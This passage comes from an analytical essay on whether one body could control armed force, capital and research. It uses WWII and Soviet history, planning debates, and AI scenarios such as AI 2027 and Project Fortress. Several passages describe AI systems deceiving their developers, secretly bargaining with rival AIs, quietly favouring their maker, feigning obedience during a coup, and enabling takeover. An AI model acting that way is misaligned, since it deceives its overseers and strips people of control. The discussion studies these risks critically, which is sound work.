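Outsiders had little chance to object. Roosevelt restricted decisions on atomic policy to himself and five others. Officials hid the cost among other military appropriations, and only a few congressional leaders learned what the money was for, and not until 1944. When Truman, then a senator investigating war contracts, asked about the plants, the Secretary of War asked him to leave them alone, and he did. He learned the details only after becoming president in April 1945. Hamilton had relied on legislators to debate military spending in front of their constituents, but most members of Congress did not know what they were funding.

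The scientists had little influence over the bomb's use. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking the president not to use it on Japan before publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The petition went up through Groves's organisation, and Truman probably did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The project's scientists had more influence after the war, when they could lobby in public. The War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run a powerful atomic commission. Many of the scientists campaigned against it, and Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead. Five civilian commissioners, nominated by the president and subject to Senate confirmation, took over from the army in January 1947. But the monopoly remained, because the new Atomic Energy Commission owned nearly all the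 country's fissile material and the plants that made it, and the law made most information about them secret.

| | War Production Board | OSRD | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Scarce materials and civilian production | Research contracts | Bomb research, plants and fissile material |
| Peak workforce | About 20,000 | About 1,500, plus contractors | About 130,000, including contractors |
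| Money | Supervised about $185 billion of output | Spent $536 million | Spent about $2 billion |
| Who could overrule it | President, Congress, and a war mobilisation office from 1943 | President and Congress | President and a small group of officials |
| What replaced it | A smaller production agency, 1945 | Several agencies, by 1947 | A civilian commission, 1947 |

None of these three bodies was a single authority. Roosevelt is a better candidate, because he was commander-in-chief and all three answered to him. But he still had to face voters, and his party lost more than 40 House seats in November 1942. The next year Congress cut off funding for the National Resources Planning Board, which had been planning the postwar economy, and the board closed before the war ended.

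Elections and courts meant Roosevelt could still be removed from office, but they did not protect a minority that most voters distrusted. The government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, out of their homes and into camps, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the removal.

### How the Soviet party joined army, plan and science

The Soviet Communist Party kept the army, capital and research under its direction mainly by controlling appointments. Party committees kept lists of important posts, such as factory director, army commander and head of a scientific institute, and nobody could take one without the relevant committee's approval. The state owned the banks, the land and nearly all the factories, so anyone who lost such a post had few other employers to turn to.

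From 1928 the Soviet party leadership set priorities in five-year plans. The state planning agency, Gosplan, turned these priorities into quantitative targets. It drew up a balance sheet of expected supplies and uses for each important product and adjusted the targets until the two roughly matched. Ministries then divided the targets among their factories. The Academy of Sciences and most research institutes depended on the same state for money, buildings and permission to publish.

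Political officers and the secret police watched the Soviet army, and three of the army's five marshals died in Stalin's purges of the late 1930s. When Germany invaded in June 1941, a State Defence Committee of five men took over direction of the war, the economy and weapons research. Stalin chaired it, also led the party and the government, and soon became supreme commander. The committee dissolved in September 1945, but its members went on running the country through the party and the ministries. Unlike the American agencies, which gave up powers that Congress had lent them, the committee had drawn its powers from a party that Stalin already controlled.

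Economists disagree about how well central direction worked, largely because official Soviet statistics were unreliable. Officially, national income grew by about 14 per cent a year between 1928 and 1940. The CIA later estimated about 6 per cent, and the Soviet economist Grigorii Khanin about 3 per cent. At those rates, output would have multiplied by 4.8, 2.0 or 1.4 over the twelve years. In 1987 Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin argued that national income had grown six- or sevenfold since 1928, compared with an official figure of about ninetyfold.

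Even on the lower estimates, the Soviet government moved resources into war production on a large scale. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that defence took 17 per cent of output in 1940 and 61 per cent in 1942. Soviet factories built about 24,000 tanks in 1942, more than twice as many as German factories. Soviet planning was only part of the reason, because Lend-Lease aid, mostly American, supplied trucks, food and metals.

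Several million people starved in 1932 and 1933 after the Soviet state had forced peasants onto collective farms and taken too much of their grain. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995) that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world once they allowed for the country's heavy investment and its level of education. Robert Allen is more favourable in *Farm to Factory* (2003). He argues that planning sped up industrialisation before the war, and he blames much of the later decline on bad investment decisions and on the military's use of scarce research staff.

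Outsiders had even more trouble measuring the army's share of the economy. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate, from 6–8 to 11–13 per cent of national output, because it had decided that Soviet factories made weapons much less efficiently than it had assumed, not because it had discovered a larger army. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a defence budget of about 77 billion roubles, whereas the government had previously published figures of about 20 billion.

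### Lysenko and the suppression of genetics

Trofim Lysenko was a Ukrainian agronomist who became known in the late 1920s for treating seeds with moisture and cold so that winter crops could be sown in spring. The effect is real in some plants, but he claimed much more for it. He rejected genes and held that plants could pass on changes caused by their surroundings. If he was right, crops could be improved quickly, which the government badly needed after collectivisation.

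Lysenko often relied on questionnaires sent to collective farms rather than on controlled trials. A farm chairman who reported that a favoured method had failed risked being accused of sabotage, so the replies were likely to be favourable. Geneticists pointed out that the evidence was weak. The most prominent of them, Nikolai Vavilov, had collected seeds from around the world to breed better crops. The police arrested him in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

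The party ended the dispute by order in August 1948. Lysenko gave a speech to the agricultural academy, where he was president, and then revealed that the party's Central Committee had approved it. Stalin had edited the text himself. Officials dismissed geneticists, closed laboratories and removed the subject from textbooks. A common but uncertain estimate is that 3,000 biologists lost their jobs or suffered worse.

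Lysenko's effect on harvests is hard to separate from the effects of bad weather, poor equipment and collective farming. The famine of 1932–33 came before he was powerful. The damage to research is clearer. Soviet biologists lost much of the period in which scientists elsewhere worked out the structure of DNA and how cells use it. Lysenko also opposed the inbreeding used to produce hybrid maize, and in the 1950s the Soviet government began buying hybrid seed from American farmers.

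Physicists fared much better. In 1949 officials were planning a conference that might have condemned relativity and quantum mechanics as bourgeois ideas, but they cancelled it. According to later recollections discussed in David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the scientists warned that there would be no atomic bomb without these theories. The story may have been embellished, but it fits what happened. Stalin needed the physicists, and could find out within a few years whether their theories worked.

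Some of the physicists then used their position to help biologists. They sheltered genetics research in atomic institutes, and in 1964 Andrei Sakharov spoke in the Academy of Sciences against promoting one of Lysenko's allies. The academicians rejected the promotion in a secret ballot. Lysenko lost most of his influence only after party leaders removed his patron, Nikita Khrushchev, that October. His error therefore remained official policy for about sixteen years, although competing laboratories could have exposed it in a few years.

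### A world authority for atomic energy

While Stalin's scientists were working on a bomb, the American government considered handing control of atomic energy to an international body. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked a panel of advisers for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the panel, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The government published the panel's plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March 1946.

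The panel thought that inspecting national atomic industries would not work. A country that enriches uranium for power stations has already done much of the work of making a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions. The panel proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant capable of making bomb material, and license countries to carry out safer activities. Because only the authority could lawfully run such plants, finding one run by anyone else would be sufficient evidence of a violation.

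The authority would also do research, including research on atomic explosives, which no country would be allowed to do for itself. Without this research, its inspectors would not recognise a new way of making a bomb, and good scientists would not want to work for it. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would alarm the others before gaining much advantage.

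Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had directed American war industry in the First World War, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Acheson and Lilienthal disliked this change because they thought that if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war whatever the voting rules were.

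The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the details of control. He refused to give up the veto. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until controls were working, while foreign inspectors surveyed Soviet territory and industry. American allies also had a dependable majority in the United Nations. American officials thought that if they destroyed their bombs first, they could not know whether Stalin was secretly building his own.

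In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because they also needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Historians still disagree about whether better terms would have helped. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, so he probably would not have accepted any plan that stopped him from building one.

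The proposed authority would have directed capital and research in one dangerous field but had no army, leaving members to enforce its decisions with their own forces. Any country could have seized the plants on its soil, which made the authority a weaker safeguard against war but also prevented it from ruling its members. An authority strong enough to stop a great power from leaving would have been much closer to a singleton.

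### Eisenhower's two warnings

The United States brought back much of its dismantled system of central direction during the Cold War. After the Korean War began in 1950, Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which restored many of the War Production Board's powers. But when Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so.

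Dwight Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in Europe before he became president. In his farewell address in January 1961, he observed that the United States had never had a permanent arms industry before, and that 3.5 million people now worked in defence. He warned against the "unwarranted influence" of a military-industrial complex. He thought the Soviet threat made the complex necessary, so he didn't propose abolishing it.

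His other warning was about research. Teams of scientists with expensive equipment were replacing the lone inventor, and a government contract could become a substitute for curiosity. He feared that federal money would dominate the universities, and that a "scientific-technological elite" might capture public policy. The federal government then paid for around two-thirds of American research and development.

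No one commanded the military-industrial complex that worried Eisenhower. Companies, officers, legislators and laboratories each gained from larger military budgets, so they could all push for them without anyone giving an order. This weakens checks in a different way from Stalin's rule, because the parties remain separate and able to object but have little reason to. Eisenhower's remedy was an alert and well-informed public, but the public would have struggled to judge programmes that the government kept secret.

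### Can a planner know enough?

Economists had been arguing for decades about whether central direction could work even with honest planners. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no real market prices for them, so planners could not tell which uses were worth the cost. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. The board would set a price for each good and tell factory managers to produce as cheaply as possible and expand production until the cost of one more unit equalled the price. It would then raise the prices of goods in shortage and lower the prices of goods in surplus.

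Friedrich Hayek gave his best-known answer in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He thought Lange and others had assumed away the hard part, because nobody has all the facts such a calculation needs. Much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which truck is about to make a half-empty journey. The people who have this knowledge often can't write it down, and it may be out of date by the time a report reaches the capital.

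Hayek argued that prices let people use knowledge they do not have. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it or find substitutes without knowing why. No planner has to ask each of them how much tin they could spare. Lange returned to the question shortly before he died in 1965 and suggested that a computer could now solve his equations almost instantly. But this does not answer Hayek's argument unless somebody could supply the computer with the facts it needs.

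Acemoglu (2023), an economist at MIT, suggested that AI may have changed the argument about central planning even if Hayek was right about the economy of his day. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. AI can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and it can let the headquarters process far more data at once.

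In the example of a café chain, it is better for the local manager to own her café if only she can know the neighbourhood's tastes. Ownership lets her keep the business if negotiations with the chain fail, so she puts more effort into learning those tastes, and in the model the headquarters works equally hard either way. Once AI can record what she knows, the advantage of her owning the café may be smaller than the gain from coordinating all the cafés.

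In their model, central ownership is certain to produce more when:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

N is the number of local managers, and K is the number of their businesses that headquarters can process. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters directs the businesses together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of her effort's value that a manager could get without headquarters.

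Suppose there are 100 managers and α is 0.2. If headquarters can process 10 businesses, the condition requires λ to exceed about 12, a huge gain. If AI lets it process all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2. Central ownership might also do better at lower values, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The model treats the managers as alike and gives every coordinated business the same gain, so the numbers are a guide to the direction of the effect but not its likely size.

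The evidence so far comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters used a computer system to tell shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart used a satellite network to decide centrally what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this evidence is consistent with their theory but does not prove it. They expect some decisions to stay local, because rare situations leave little data, distant controllers may react too slowly, and the law may require a human to decide.

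Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks AI could just as well disperse control. In a reply to the chapter, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too, for example about marketing and supply chains. If AI makes this knowledge easy to copy, a café owner might no longer need the chain. That depends on many people having access to capable AI, which he thinks is likely if several developers keep competing. Goldfarb also doubts that we can learn much about socialism or command economies from a model of headquarters and managers. He has a point, since Walmart can observe competitors' prices and go bankrupt if it plans badly, while a single authority would have no competitors at home.

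### Information and incentives are different problems

A planner with unlimited computing power would still need people to report the truth, and would have to be willing to act on it. Soviet factory managers had good reasons not to exceed the plan in quantity or quality. If a manager beat this year's target, the ministry was likely to raise next year's, so managers hid spare capacity and asked for more materials than they needed. In the Uzbek cotton scandal of the 1970s and 1980s, officials instead overstated output, reporting harvests that did not exist and collecting the payments.

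AI could reduce this kind of cheating by using satellites to measure cotton fields and sensors to count what leaves a factory. But people have to install the sensors and report the data, and a ruler can punish them for reporting accurately. The 1937 Soviet census counted millions fewer people than Stalin had claimed, partly because so many had died in the famine. The government suppressed the results and arrested the statisticians who produced them. Lysenko's critics had also given the authorities good evidence that he was wrong, and neither failure came from a lack of information or computing power.

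The only incentive in the café model is the incentive to work hard. All the parties choose the ownership arrangement together at the start and bargain over the proceeds. People living under a single authority would not have chosen it and could not take their skills to another one. The model gives a reason to think central direction could become more productive with AI, but no reason to think the director would share the gains or admit a mistake.

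### What two wartime cases can show

Central direction of research can succeed, as it did when Bush's office helped to produce working radar, mass-produced penicillin and the early atomic programme. Joining armies, capital and research need not lead to permanent rule, since the Americans took most of the arrangement apart. But the Soviet case shows that a government can keep it going long after the emergency has passed.

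The Soviet and American cases are much weaker evidence about causes. The Soviet party had already eliminated organised opposition before it took over most of the economy, so joint control may have strengthened its dictatorship rather than created it. The Americans started with elections, private companies and an independent legislature, and they knew roughly when to stop because Germany and Japan surrendered. During the Cold War, which had no obvious end, they kept a large military industry and a secret atomic programme for decades.

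War also makes central direction look better than it is, because the aim is unusually clear, many people cooperate willingly, and a planner who needs more tanks doesn't have to know what millions of consumers would prefer. Even American war production may have been less successful than it appeared. Alexander Field argues in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that manufacturing productivity fell during the war, as companies struggled with unfamiliar products and shortages.

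The two cases aren't independent, either. Each country armed partly because of the other, and Soviet spies supplied much of the design for the first Soviet bomb. Both governments also needed millions of soldiers and workers and thousands of scientists, and Stalin's treatment of the physicists suggests that this need could restrain even him. Neither case shows how a government would behave if machines did most of that work.

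## How could governments and companies grant such control to one body?

Roosevelt and Congress gave the wartime agencies their powers in stages, and each stage looked reasonable during the emergency. A government could do something similar with advanced AI. None has, so the fullest accounts of how it might happen are fictional.

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, a month-by-month story with two endings. In the "race" ending, AI systems kill almost everybody in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials keeps control of AI.

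### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

In the story, an invented American company, OpenBrain, is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain has an AI system called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any human. Some of the company's researchers suspect that Agent-4 is deceiving them, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*.

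The White House is already nervous about the speed of AI progress and about how much power a private company has acquired. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee made up of company leaders and several government employees. Officials consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but back off after employees protest. Members of Congress are sending subpoenas at the time, but the White House doesn't need a new law because it only has to amend a contract.

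The committee then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. Some researchers argue that the whole project now depends on a system they cannot trust. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would give up the lead over China. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, so humanity survives in the story if two of the ten members change their minds. A real decision of this kind could easily rest with as few people, although the vote is mainly a device for splitting the story in two.

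After voting to slow down, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers. They catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build Safer-1, a system whose reasoning they can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent starts to catch up.

In November the President, seeking to protect the lead, negotiates with the other American AI companies. He then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The United States has about 70 per cent in all, but the part outside OpenBrain is scattered among small sites, in critical use or too difficult to secure.

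The rival executives get a share of the control in return. The committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. It adopts some rules for itself:

- The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the goals and principles the AI systems are supposed to follow.
- The AI systems must put the committee's formal orders ahead of orders from any one leader.
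- The AI systems should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future systems.
- Every member can read the logs of everyone else's conversations with the AI systems, so that nobody can secretly get their help in plotting against the others.

These rules protect the members from one another, but they protect the public only when the members disagree. The Venetian councils likewise did more for noblemen than for anybody else. During the 2028 election campaign, for example, the committee could use its AI as the best campaign adviser in the world. Its members support different candidates, and the shared logs prevent them from getting advice in secret. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly out of principle and partly because somebody might blow the whistle. If every member were an ally of the President, the same rules would do little for his opponent.

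### From a committee to joint control

By February 2028 OpenBrain's latest system, Safer-3, is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. It sets out three options for dealing with China: do nothing, race for overwhelming superiority, or make a deal. The President consults the committee and chooses to race. OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, starts buying car factories and converting them to robot production, and the Pentagon gets priority. In April OpenBrain finishes Safer-4, which is superintelligent. Copies of it later advise politicians, direct factories and help regulate medicines.

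Because the committee controls Safer-4, it has a large say over armed force, capital and research, even though private owners still hold most of the capital and the President is still commander-in-chief. By 2030 the AI systems have organised the overthrow of the Chinese government, and other countries are joining a world government under American control.

Kokotajlo and colleagues doubt that a committee this powerful could keep leaving democratic politics alone. People would eventually realise who controlled the AI and demand that elected institutions take over. The committee would then have to give up its power or use the AI to end democracy, in which case it could probably make its rule permanent. Kokotajlo and colleagues find both outcomes plausible. Members who favoured democracy could alert Congress, and a divided committee could not set all the AI systems against Congress. But some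 members would be ambitious, some would fear what honest AI investigators might find in their past, and Safer-4's successors might offer them an unusually safe way to seize power. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, labels this stage "OpenBrain Committee Takeover" in its summary, although the committee mostly behaves well in the story.

Kokotajlo and colleagues are not proposing any of this. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then wrote the slowdown ending as their best guess at how people could stay in control from the same starting point. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they do not endorse many of the other choices in either ending, and they consider the slowdown ending's technical assumptions optimistic.

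The President's February 2028 choice to race probably made reversal hard, even though the merger in November looks like the bigger step. After the merger, Congress could still have ordered OpenBrain to hand back the chips, and human police and soldiers would have enforced the order. A few months later, Congress would have been dealing with a company whose AI systems were advising the government and designing its weapons. The merger made the President's choice easier because the executives with the most money and expertise to oppose OpenBrain had joined it.

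### What the Defense Production Act allows

The scenario stretches the Defense Production Act, a real US law. The Act lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and lets the government collect information from industry and pay to expand production. In 2023 a Biden administration order used the information power to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The original 1950 Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers will also lapse unless Congress keeps renewing them.

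Under this law, a president could plausibly order a cloud company to serve one laboratory ahead of its other customers. It is much harder to read the Act as allowing a president to shut down five companies' research projects and make them sell their chips to a competitor. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly concede this in a note, saying the move is politically and legally possible because the companies' leaders cooperate: they don't sue, and they accept token payments for the compute.

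The transfer of control in the story therefore depends mostly on consent, and the Act gives that consent a legal form. This makes the step less far-fetched politically, because each executive is losing the race and can get a seat on the winning committee by agreeing. But the executives' consent does not settle the matter for everyone else. Shareholders who received a token payment for some of the most valuable hardware in the world would have a strong reason to sue.

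### Project Fortress

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, describes a slower fictional scenario with no dramatic vote. In 2029 an invented company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. The US government responds with Project Fortress, which puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and provides the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

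By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. Hundreds of millions of AI workers take orders from the council, which also controls most of the tax base and has the most influence over infrastructure, the redistribution of income and which AI systems the military buys. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox, which would give one company 60 per cent of the compute used to train and run American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would lead to economic collapse and let China overtake the United States. Citizens who ask their AI advisers, most of which are Apex or Paradox products, hear that the merger is in the national interest, and the president's proposal fails.

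Apex is two votes short of a majority on the council, but the other six members get their information through systems that Apex built, and those systems subtly favour Apex. Counting seats therefore overstates the council's control over the company. By 2035 the executives of the merged firms could take over the council openly, but they do not need to.

The council chooses what the army buys, which matters more as weapons come to depend on AI, but it never commands the army, and generals still answer to the president. It comes closer to being a single authority over capital and research than any American wartime agency did.

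The failure to block the merger shows that reversal was already hard by 2032. The important decision came in 2029, when the government let a company supply the information that officials used to oversee it. After that, officials lacked independent advice and would have needed it to notice the problem. A second supplier would have helped in 2029, but less so after the merger.

80,000 Hours calls the scenario very stylised and accepts that events could go in many other ways. One of the scenario's stronger assumptions is that the American economy triples by 2035 while other countries stagnate. If the tripling began in 2029, the economy would have to grow by about 20 per cent a year.

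### A secret project that provokes a rival

Other governments do very little in Project Fortress. They do much more in *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and in whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop the most advanced systems. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives the full stories, of which "Arms Race" has the most government control of research.

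In 2026 FrontierAI, an invented company, shows the US National Security Council a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software. The President starts a secret partnership with the AI industry, an "AI Manhattan Project", in government-owned data centres with no outside connections. FrontierAI wants to be the only partner, but the President brings in all three leading laboratories. About 200 trusted employees and officials know about the project, and the companies tell their other staff vague lies.

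This puts AI research, intelligence and military work under one president, though it leaves most of the economy alone. China, the project's target, quickly discovers it despite the secrecy. China then merges its own AI companies into a consortium with the government, and in 2027 it steals FrontierAI's models with the help of an insider. By 2028 the Chinese president fears that the United States is about to gain an unassailable military advantage. He proposes a pause in military AI development and says that China is resisting a single world order governed by AI and dominated by America. The US government refuses because neither side could verify that the other had stopped.

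The story then has two endings, and neither produces a single authority. In one, China invades Taiwan and the two powers bomb each other's data centres. In the other, a nuclear standoff leads to an uneasy truce, outside monitors, and eventually three rival blocs. The attempt to concentrate power in one country gives another country a reason to do the same. *AI 2027* avoids this outcome only because the American and Chinese AI systems make a bargain without the Chinese government's knowledge.

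In "Arms Race", the decision to start the project in secret was hard to reverse. Once China had copied the project, neither government could close its own without trusting the other. Secrecy also weakened domestic checks, because when Congress finally held hearings, officials and executives told it very little.

Özcan and colleagues also describe a corporate route, in a scenario called "Big AI". In it, three American companies control about 85 per cent of the world market for advanced AI by 2027. When the European Union tries to tighten its data protection rules, the companies warn that they may withdraw their services, and the EU gives way. The companies then give several American states the same warning. Each state might prefer stricter rules if all the others adopted them, but no state wants to be the only one to lose its AI services.

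In "Big AI", companies gain power without any government deciding to give it to them. Thousands of businesses and public offices each choose a convenient supplier, and by the time the companies make their first threat, their customers are all too dependent to switch. This is still a long way from a single authority over armies, capital and research, because the companies have no army, elections continue, and people keep most of their civil liberties.

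| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Project Fortress | "Arms Race" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Ten to twenty executives and officials | Nine council members, three from Apex | The President, with three laboratories |
| How it starts | Amended contract, then the Defense Production Act | Classified government council | Secret partnership |
| Armed force | AI that designs and directs new weapons | Procurement of military AI | AI for intelligence and military use |
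| Capital | Half of world AI compute, robot factories | Most of the tax base, infrastructure investment | Government-owned data centres |
| Research | All the leading American projects | All American AI development | The three leading laboratories |
| Hard to reverse after | The choice to race, February 2028 | Apex supplies the council's systems, 2029 | The secret start, 2026 |

### How much can a scenario show?

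A scenario can show that a series of events is coherent, and writing one means specifying who agrees to what. To describe how governments might centralise AI, Kokotajlo and colleagues had to find a law, a reason for rival executives to agree to it and a set of voting rules. Readers can now object to each of these. The Centre for Future Generations similarly wants policymakers to use several scenarios to test whether a policy would work in all of them. It describes its figures for compute and research automation as directional rather than precise.

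A scenario cannot show that its ending is likely. In *AI 2027*, five of the steps towards permanent rule by the committee are these: the government sets up a joint committee, the committee votes to slow down, the other companies merge into OpenBrain, the superintelligence obeys the committee, and the committee keeps its power. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. The result is very sensitive to these guesses. It would be about 33 per cent at 80 per cent a step, and about 0.2 per cent at 30 per cent.

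The 3 per cent applies to one path, and others might lead to the same outcome. For instance, a committee that raced ahead instead of voting to slow down could also end up in control if its AI happened to obey it. If there were ten mutually exclusive paths, each with a 3 per cent chance, the total would be about 30 per cent. Nobody knows how many paths there are or how likely each one is, so the calculation is a poor reason to dismiss the outcome, though it does give reason to distrust any single story.

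People also tend to make the opposite mistake and find a story more believable as it gains detail. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. *AI 2027* has dates, vote counts and percentages on nearly every page, and readers should allow for their effect.

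The different groups that have imagined an American council of executives and officials were not very independent of one another. The Centre for Future Generations thanks Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project for their advice, along with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours. The scenarios are better regarded as versions of one idea that circulates among people who know one another.

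Some of the predictions in *AI 2027* can now be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted. Most of their qualitative predictions were roughly on schedule. The scenario came out 30 months before the date it gives for its fictional committee. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, that gap would be about 46 months, and the committee would meet in early 2029. But the grades mostly cover technology, and accurate predictions about benchmarks would not show that the scenario is right about rival executives giving up their chips.

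### What the US government had done by October 2026

The political steps can be compared only with what governments do, and the US government did three relevant things in 2026.

The earliest case was the US government's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, relied on its power as a customer and on laws that let it exclude suppliers whose products an adversary might use to sabotage its systems. The President relied on his authority over federal agencies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a public statement in February that the department had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its restrictions. He pointed out that this contradicted the threat to exclude Anthropic, since the government would be calling Claude both a security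 risk and essential to national security.

If the administration had used the Act in this way and the courts had allowed it, an army could have dictated terms to a laboratory that had refused it, the closest real event so far to the merger in *AI 2027*. Instead, the department shut the company out. That punished Anthropic, but the company kept control of its models, staff and compute, and a government can't direct a company's research by refusing to buy from it. Anthropic also sued, with mixed results, whereas the scenario's most convenient assumption is that its executives don't.

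On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

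The accord came a year before the fictional Oversight Committee and involves some of the same people, but it only loosely coordinates the companies. Each board watches its own company, and any signatory can leave without breaking the law. Officials do not sit on a joint management committee, and the companies do not pool their compute. Still, the accord shows that fierce competitors will sign an agreement on AI when a president asks them to, at least when it requires little of them.

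Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton's existing job lets him coordinate the intelligence agencies and shape their budgets. He commands no troops and directs no private investment. A presidential appointment cannot by itself give him power over a company's research.

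Clayton may know more about the laboratories than most officials do, and an office with good information and the president's support can have influence well beyond its legal powers. Roosevelt also created the War Production Board by executive order, and it could give orders to factories because he gave it powers Congress had granted him. If Trump delegated his powers under the Defense Production Act to Clayton's office, it could decide which laboratories got compute first. It would still need something like the fictional executives' consent to merge the laboratories.

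## Could one group take such control through a technological lead?

Almost every step in the scenarios about councils and committees needs somebody's agreement. For example, rival executives give up their chips, or officials sign a contract they could have refused. A group with a big enough technological lead might not need that agreement. But it would have to be far enough ahead of everyone else in its own country to take over the state, and that state would also have to be far enough ahead of other countries to overpower or outgrow them. A group with only the first lead would run a national dictatorship with foreign rivals, while a country with only the second could still be a democracy.

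### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

The fullest account of how a small group might take over a state is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It starts from a forecast that AI systems will surpass the best human experts at the skills that matter for seizing power, such as strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and will be able to run robots that do physical work. According to the report, people disagree about whether and when this will happen, but many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible within five or ten years.

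These systems would also be numerous. If by 2030 an AI system needed no more computation than a human brain, one company could perhaps afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies. The copies would not need to sleep, so they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. This estimate depends mostly on the assumption that AI systems will be that efficient by 2030.

The argument then needs four more premises:

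- AI systems can replace the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation a ruler now needs.
- Armies, governments and companies will actually use them in these roles, because those that hold back will fear falling behind.
- Somebody can get the systems to serve a few particular people, or can keep the best systems for those people's use.
- Controlling part of a country's forces is enough. In the past, a few battalions have carried out successful coups when the rest of the army stayed out of the way, which fits Singh's account of coups as coordination games.

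If all this is right, a small group, or even one person, could overthrow an established democracy. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines would have whatever loyalties their developers and commanders gave them.

The argument does not require AI to be safe. A coup might still succeed if the AI systems were only pretending to obey, and they might then remove the coup's leader. It also does not require one company to be ahead of all the others, although Forethought thinks the risk is much higher if one is.

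### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

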